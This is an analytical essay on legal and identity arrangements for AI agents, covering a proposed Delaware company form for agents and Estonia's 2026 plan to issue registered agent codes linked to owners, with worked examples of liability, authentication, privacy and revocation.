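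One rule in the proposal could hurt people who deal with an AIC. A contract would bind the company only if its compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority. The company controls that system, so if it regretted a purchase, a gap in its own records might let it escape the contract and leave the furniture shop with forty chairs made to order. A court should instead presume that the agent had authority whenever the company can't produce the log.

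An AIC could also protect its owner from the cost of harm. Suppose an agent earns €50,000 a year and has a 2% chance each year of causing €5 million of damage. The expected damage is twice the profit, so an owner who had to pay for all of it would not run the agent. If the owner has put only €100,000 into an AIC and can lose no more than that, the calculation changes:

| | Expected loss to the owner per year | Profit after expected loss |
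|---|---|---|
| Owner pays for all damage | 2% × €5,000,000 = €100,000 | −€50,000 |
| Owner can lose only €100,000 | 2% × €100,000 = €2,000 | €48,000 |

The owner now profits from an agent that does more harm than good, and even a victim who traces the damage perfectly will recover at most 2% of it.

Supporters could reply that owners can already do this by putting an agent in an ordinary limited company, and that an AIC would face stricter conditions. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, a summary of the Fortune commentary, mentions a capital requirement, activity logs and a duty to tell the other party that the company is part of a test. The state could suspend or dissolve an AIC, banking would be prohibited, and the programme would end after 30 months. The member's protection from liability would be conditional. These conditions are advantages over a shell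 company with £1 of capital.

But an ordinary company has human directors, and a court can ban a dishonest one from running another company. If an agent makes all the decisions, the court can pursue only the member, which may be another company. An owner could also let one AIC fail and carry on the same business through a new one. Companies House already deals with this practice, which it calls phoenixism, in companies run by people.

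In the example, the owner would have to put more than €2.5 million of capital at risk before the expected loss exceeded the profit, and few small businesses could set that much aside. Compulsory insurance would be easier to afford. A policy that covered the full €5 million would cost at least €100,000 a year, more than the agent earns, so its owner would have to make it safer or stop using it. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the agent's logs before anything went wrong. However, insurers have little experience to help them estimate the 2% risk, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

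Shipping has relied on compulsory insurance for decades, partly because many ships belong to companies that own nothing else. When the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999, its registered owner was a Maltese company of this kind. The ship's compulsory insurance provided about €13 million, and an international fund financed by oil importers raised the total available to about €185 million. French courts later also held the oil company Total liable because it had been careless in vetting the ship, even though it didn't own it. An AIC law could work similarly, with insurance for each company, an industry fund for larger losses, and no protection for a member or developer whose own carelessness contributed to the harm.

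## Estonia's agent code, taken step by step

On 17 June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced that the country would create official digital identities for AI agents, or "AI ID codes". The Estonian Government's announcement, *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), describes agents that could act for people, companies or organisations within limits that others could check. An owner might let an agent look at data but not change it, or prepare a payment but not send it. Michal said it must be clear who is ultimately responsible for what an agent does, but the announcement gave no rule for deciding this and no start date for the codes.

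The plan is meant to stop agents from logging in as their owners, according to The Next Web's *Estonia wants to give every AI agent its own ID number*. Shared logins are riskier in Estonia than in most countries because one login there can open a person's tax records, prescriptions and bank account.

### From June to November

The plan became more detailed over the summer and then got smaller. In the version that the economy ministry presented on 24 September, Estonian citizens, legal residents and e-residents (foreigners with an Estonian state-issued digital identity) could choose to register agents, and one person could have several for different purposes (Tähismaa, 2026, *Ministeerium*). The state's Information System Authority (RIA) would build the system for registering agents and checking whom they act for.

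The ministry was preparing three pilots. In one, an agent would summarise the past ten years of a person's blood tests. In another, it would file VAT returns and monthly payroll tax returns. In the third, it would pay invoices from a bank account within limits. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, gave the example of an agent that pays invoices of up to €100 and has to ask its owner about larger ones. Each bank or office could set its own conditions for agents, or ban them.

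The pilots would test different risks. Each mistaken payment under that limit costs at most €100, and a taxpayer can correct a wrong return, but nobody can make leaked blood test results private again.

By October the draft law let only individuals register agents, one each, and the government would see how that worked before going further, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), a summary of a report by the public broadcaster ERR. This narrower version does not suit the tax pilot well, since companies file most VAT and payroll returns. A self-employed person could still take part. Perhaps a company director could too, but only if the director's authority to file for the company extends to the director's agent.

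The ministry gave other bodies 12 days to respond to the draft. *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reported on 19 October that practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had already criticised the draft.

The cabinet still approved a bill on 12 November to amend the Public Information Act, which governs the state's databases among other things, so that people could register a unique agent code (Teige (2026), in *Estonia’s Code for AI*). The stated aim is to distinguish a person's actions from an agent's, and to guarantee that the agent's actions are safe, controllable and tied to a particular person. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR trick, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода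 для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

After cabinet approval, the bill must still pass three readings in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, which can change it. Estonia holds a parliamentary election in March 2027, and the bill will lapse if the outgoing parliament doesn't finish work on it.

### A number that works as an address

Estonia could draft a law this quickly because it already had most of the parts, which Luukas Ilves describes in *Built for Delegation* (2026). Ilves, formerly the Estonian government's chief information officer, supports the plan, but the article gives his personal views, not government policy.

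Every resident has an 11-digit personal code, the *isikukood*. Banks, pharmacies, schools and state registers all file their records under it, so they can match records about the same person when they exchange data. The code isn't secret, and it appears on invoices and class lists. Knowing someone's code isn't enough to log in as them, because that also requires their ID card or phone and a PIN.

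American organisations used the Social Security number both to identify people and as proof of identity, which is why a stolen one is valuable. Ilves says Estonia has no comparable trade in stolen numbers, which is plausible but covers only one kind of fraud. Criminals in Estonia phone people and talk them into entering their PINs, and they could presumably talk someone into authorising an agent in the same way.

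The other part is a habit of formal delegation. An accountant files a company's taxes under their own identity, with rights the company has granted, rather than borrowing the owner's login. Parents can see their children's prescriptions. An employee may be able to prepare company bank payments that only a board member can approve. Ilves found at least 191 separate permissions he could grant for tax and customs reporting alone.

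Each of these mandates links two identifiers. With invented details, a few entries might look like this:

| Who gives permission | Who receives it | What it covers | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bakery | Its accountant | Filing VAT returns | 31 December |
| An elderly father | His daughter | Seeing his prescriptions | He withdraws it |
| A translator | The translator's agent code | Filing VAT returns | 30 June |

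Estonians already do the kind of thing shown in the first two rows. The agent code would add the third. Today an agent can't appear in the second column because it has no number to put there, so the tax office's computer identifies only the translator.

For public services, a shared system called Pääsuke manages and checks many of these permissions. The law around it is still developing. A June 2024 draft, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja keeleseaduse muutmise seadus* (2024), proposed adding a central system for managing mandates to the same Public Information Act. A February 2026 legal opinion on extending Pääsuke, published by RIA (2026), examines, among other things, RIA's authority to manage the extension.

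### One code, many agents

In the design Ilves describes, a person would ask for a "linked machine identity". It would have the same format as a personal code but start with a 9, so that anyone could recognise it as a machine's. Human codes start with a digit from 1 to 8, which shows the person's sex and century of birth. The new codes would go in a separate register, and each would point to its owner.

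The code would identify everything that a person's software does in that person's name, whichever programs do it, rather than any individual agent. Ilves cites the Estonian technologist Taavi Kotka, who notes that one person may run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day. Registering each one would be hopeless, but a person could entrust one lasting identity to all of them.

This makes the October limit of one agent per person harder to interpret. It could mean one code with any number of programs behind it, which would restrict people very little. It could also mean one program, so somebody who wants help with both invoices and blood tests would have to give both jobs to the same agent. That would be risky, because an agent with access to medical records could follow instructions hidden in a stranger's invoice. Vahtras's explanation favours the first meaning. The minister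 says the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but wouldn't give agents identities of their own.

The explanation also corrects much of the press coverage. Under the ministry's plan, an agent is not a separate person and has no rights of its own, and everything it does counts as connected with the person who put it to use. Ilves likewise says that nobody is aiming to give agents rights or legal personhood, although he adds the word "now" in brackets. Bloomberg's June headline, "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers", was therefore wrong, and so was a former Estonian minister's claim that the country was about to create its first official non-human member of society. The government had contributed to the confusion by announcing "digital identities for AI agents", which is close to the opposite of what Vahtras said in October.

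The Estonian state would issue the code itself, whereas China's standard leaves this to registration providers. Estonia has already checked the identity of everyone who could apply, so it can vouch for the link between a code and a person at almost no extra cost. The September plan mentions no test of the software, so a bank would learn from the code whose agent it was dealing with, but not whether the agent was any good. The government wants to test the system before raising recognition of the code abroad with the European Union.

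### A code without a key

Suppose the translator's agent files a VAT return. In a complete system, the tax office would need to go through something like these steps:

1. The agent proves that it holds a secret key belonging to the translator's agent code.
2. The tax office looks up the code and finds the translator's personal code.
3. It checks that the translator has given the agent code permission to file VAT returns, and that the permission is still in force.
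4. It accepts the return and records that an agent filed it.

The agent code supplies the second step and Estonia's mandates could supply the third, but the sharpest criticism of the draft concerns the first. Arne Ansper, development manager at the IT company Cybernetica, told ERR that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, both about as good as those of an ID card or its phone-based equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. Otherwise anybody who had seen the code could send a return under it. The personal code can be public only because authentication is separate, and an agent code that anyone can recognise needs the same protection.

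That lock is difficult to build. An ID card keeps its key inside a chip, and the holder must enter a PIN to use it. An agent that works at night can't wait for its owner to do that, and an owner who gives it the PIN lets it sign anything. So the agent needs its own key, which will often be stored on a company's server. The server may be easier to break into than the chip on the translator's card. Ansper warned that if agents had weaker security and their owners gave them broad authority, the country's overall security could fall.

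Both conditions in that warning matter. An agent that can pay only small invoices could get by with a weaker key than one that can sell a flat. The draft's defenders could therefore answer Ansper by proposing a rule that ties the strength of the key to the size of the permission, but someone would have to write it.

European Union law provides for electronic signatures by people and electronic seals by organisations. An agent is neither a person nor an organisation, so its owner probably still has to sign any document that needs a signature. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, which describes a related project, similarly states that permission to carry out a task doesn't by itself satisfy a requirement for approval or a signature. Permission to read information also shouldn't imply permission to act on it.

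Cybernetica sent the government 11 pages of comments. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, said adopting it unchanged could be dangerous, and recommended that ministries not approve it. The company helped to build Estonia's digital state, so its opinion carries weight. It also developed the technology behind Smart-ID and could well profit from a rule that agents need strong authentication, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. The plan has at least one tension, because its stated aim is to guarantee that agents' actions are safe, and a register can't do that by recording whose agents they are.

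By the deadline, the State Chancellery, which serves the prime minister and had published the June announcement, was the only government body that had approved the draft. No ministry had approved it, but that doesn't mean any had rejected it, and 12 days is a short time to study a new kind of identity. The cabinet still approved a bill in the middle of November.

Vahtras defends the plan by pointing out that people already let agents go through their email and bank balances, and give them credit card details to book a cheap flight and choose a seat. The minister argues that this is why the state has to regulate agents. These are real risks, but the flight is a poor example of what the code would fix, because a foreign airline has no connection to an Estonian register and will still ask for a card number. A payment card with a low limit would protect the traveller better.

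Ilves wrote in August, before the draft went out for comment, so he wasn't replying to Cybernetica. But he partly answers the objection by describing an identity that software can "authenticate as and act through", which requires a key as well as a number. He and Ansper may not disagree very much if the law and RIA's system provide a key, but Ansper's objection still applies if people get only the number.

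RIA's timetable suggests that much of this is unfinished. *Reason Reserve* is a €1 million project that started in May 2026 and runs until April 2028. The agent code covers how a person grants authority to an agent, and RIA's project covers how a public service checks that authority. The project's tasks include working out how a service can establish whom an agent represents and what the agent may do, then testing this on one complete service. Parliament could easily pass the law a year or more before RIA has the results. That would do little harm if the law allowed only a small trial, which is a good argument for the October limits.

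### What a missing code means

The code shows when a registered agent is acting, but because registration is voluntary, a login without the code could come from a person or an agent. Owners can still give an agent their PINs, and the tax office will see an ordinary login. The bill therefore only partly achieves its first aim, telling people and agents apart. Still, owners have a good reason to register an agent if they can then limit it to one kind of tax return, since handing over a PIN gives it access to everything.

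Few Estonians would be unable to register for lack of papers, since nearly all residents already have a personal code. The people most obviously left out are those who act through companies. As Vahtras will know from having run the e-residency programme, many e-residents joined to run an Estonian company from abroad, so an agent that can act for them only as private individuals may be of little use.

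A less obvious gap involves carers. A daughter who manages her father's prescriptions has his permission to see them, but it isn't clear that she could pass that permission on to her agent. In Ilves's terms, this would require a second row in the table, from the daughter to her agent code. When the father agreed to the first row, he may not have expected a program to read his medical records.

### The same number at every service

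Unlike a pairwise identifier, Estonia's agent code would be the same number for every service, so services could match their records with one another.

The tax office and the bank already have the translator's personal code, so they learn little from the agent code beyond which actions the translator left to software. Even so, a bank could learn that a customer has an agent pay every bill at three in the morning, and might draw conclusions about the customer's health or finances.

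The greater risk is that businesses that have never needed a personal code, such as flower shops and dating sites, start asking for this one to keep out bots. People would then leave the same permanent number on sites across the web, and anyone with access to the register could connect it to a name. Authorities would have that access, because the register is partly meant to let them check whom an agent acts for. Estonia could prevent most of this by giving private websites pairwise identifiers, which are different for each site. It would then need a list of the services that may ask for the real code.

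Estonians can see which bodies have looked at their records in many state databases, a protection that most countries lack. Extending this to the agent register would let the translator notice if the police had looked up the code 40 times.

The blood-test pilot has a privacy problem that no numbering system can solve. A mandate can let an agent read ten years of results, but the agent may then send them to a model on a server in another country. RIA's principles would limit the use of data to what is necessary and permitted. To enforce this limit, the health fund would need to know where the agent runs, or summarise the results on its own computers and give the agent only the summary.

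### Three agents and a wrong VAT return

Suppose the law follows Ilves's design, and a self-employed translator in Tartu runs three agents behind one code. One files tax returns, one pays invoices and one summarises blood tests. In March the tax agent misreads a €10,000 job as €1,000. Estonian VAT is 24%, so the return declares €2,160 too little. The tax office notices 30 days after the payment was due. The translator owes the missing tax plus about €39 in interest, charged at 0.06% a day.

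The tax office can see quite a lot about the return, but almost nothing about the agent:

| Question | Can the tax office tell from the code and the mandate? |
|---|---|
| Did a registered agent file the return? | Yes, the code starts with a 9 |
| On whose behalf? | Yes, the register links the code to the translator |
| Was it allowed to file VAT returns? | Yes |
| Which of the three agents filed it? | No, unless each has its own key or identifier |
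| Which model was it using? | No |
| What had the translator told it to do? | No |
| Did the translator check the figures first? | No, unless the system asked for a confirmation |

The first three answers are enough to collect the tax. The translator is responsible for the return, just as if an accountant had made the mistake, because the plan ties everything an agent does to the person who uses it.

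The translator now wants to stop the tax agent before it files next month's return. Cancelling the code would do this, but it would also stop the other two agents. An electricity bill due the next day would go unpaid, and the bank could not tell that the problem was about VAT. If the translator later got a new code, every mandate that named the old one would need replacing, because a mandate links two particular numbers.

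Smaller steps would do less damage, provided the system offers them:

| What the translator cancels | Tax agent | Invoice agent | Blood-test agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The permission to file VAT returns | Can't file them | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| The tax agent's own key, if it has one | Locked out | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| A key that all three share | Locked out | Stops until it gets a new key | Stops until it gets a new key |
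| The code | Locked out | Locked out | Locked out |

Withdrawing the permission is the best response to an honest mistake, but the wrong one if a criminal has taken over the tax agent and all three agents share a key. The criminal could no longer file returns, but could still use the key to pay invoices and read the blood tests. The September plan doesn't say whether each agent would get its own key. Estonia handled a similar choice well in 2017, when it found a flaw in its identity cards and suspended the certificates on them without changing people's numbers.

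None of these steps changes the return the agent has already filed. The translator has to send a corrected one, and will probably do it by hand.

The translator might reasonably want the €39 back from the company that supplied the tax agent. The company could reply that one of the other two agents filed the return, or that the translator typed the wrong figure. The tax office's records couldn't disprove either claim, because they show only the translator's code, so the translator would have to rely on the company's own logs. An extra field in each filing identifying the particular agent would let the translator prove which one filed the return.
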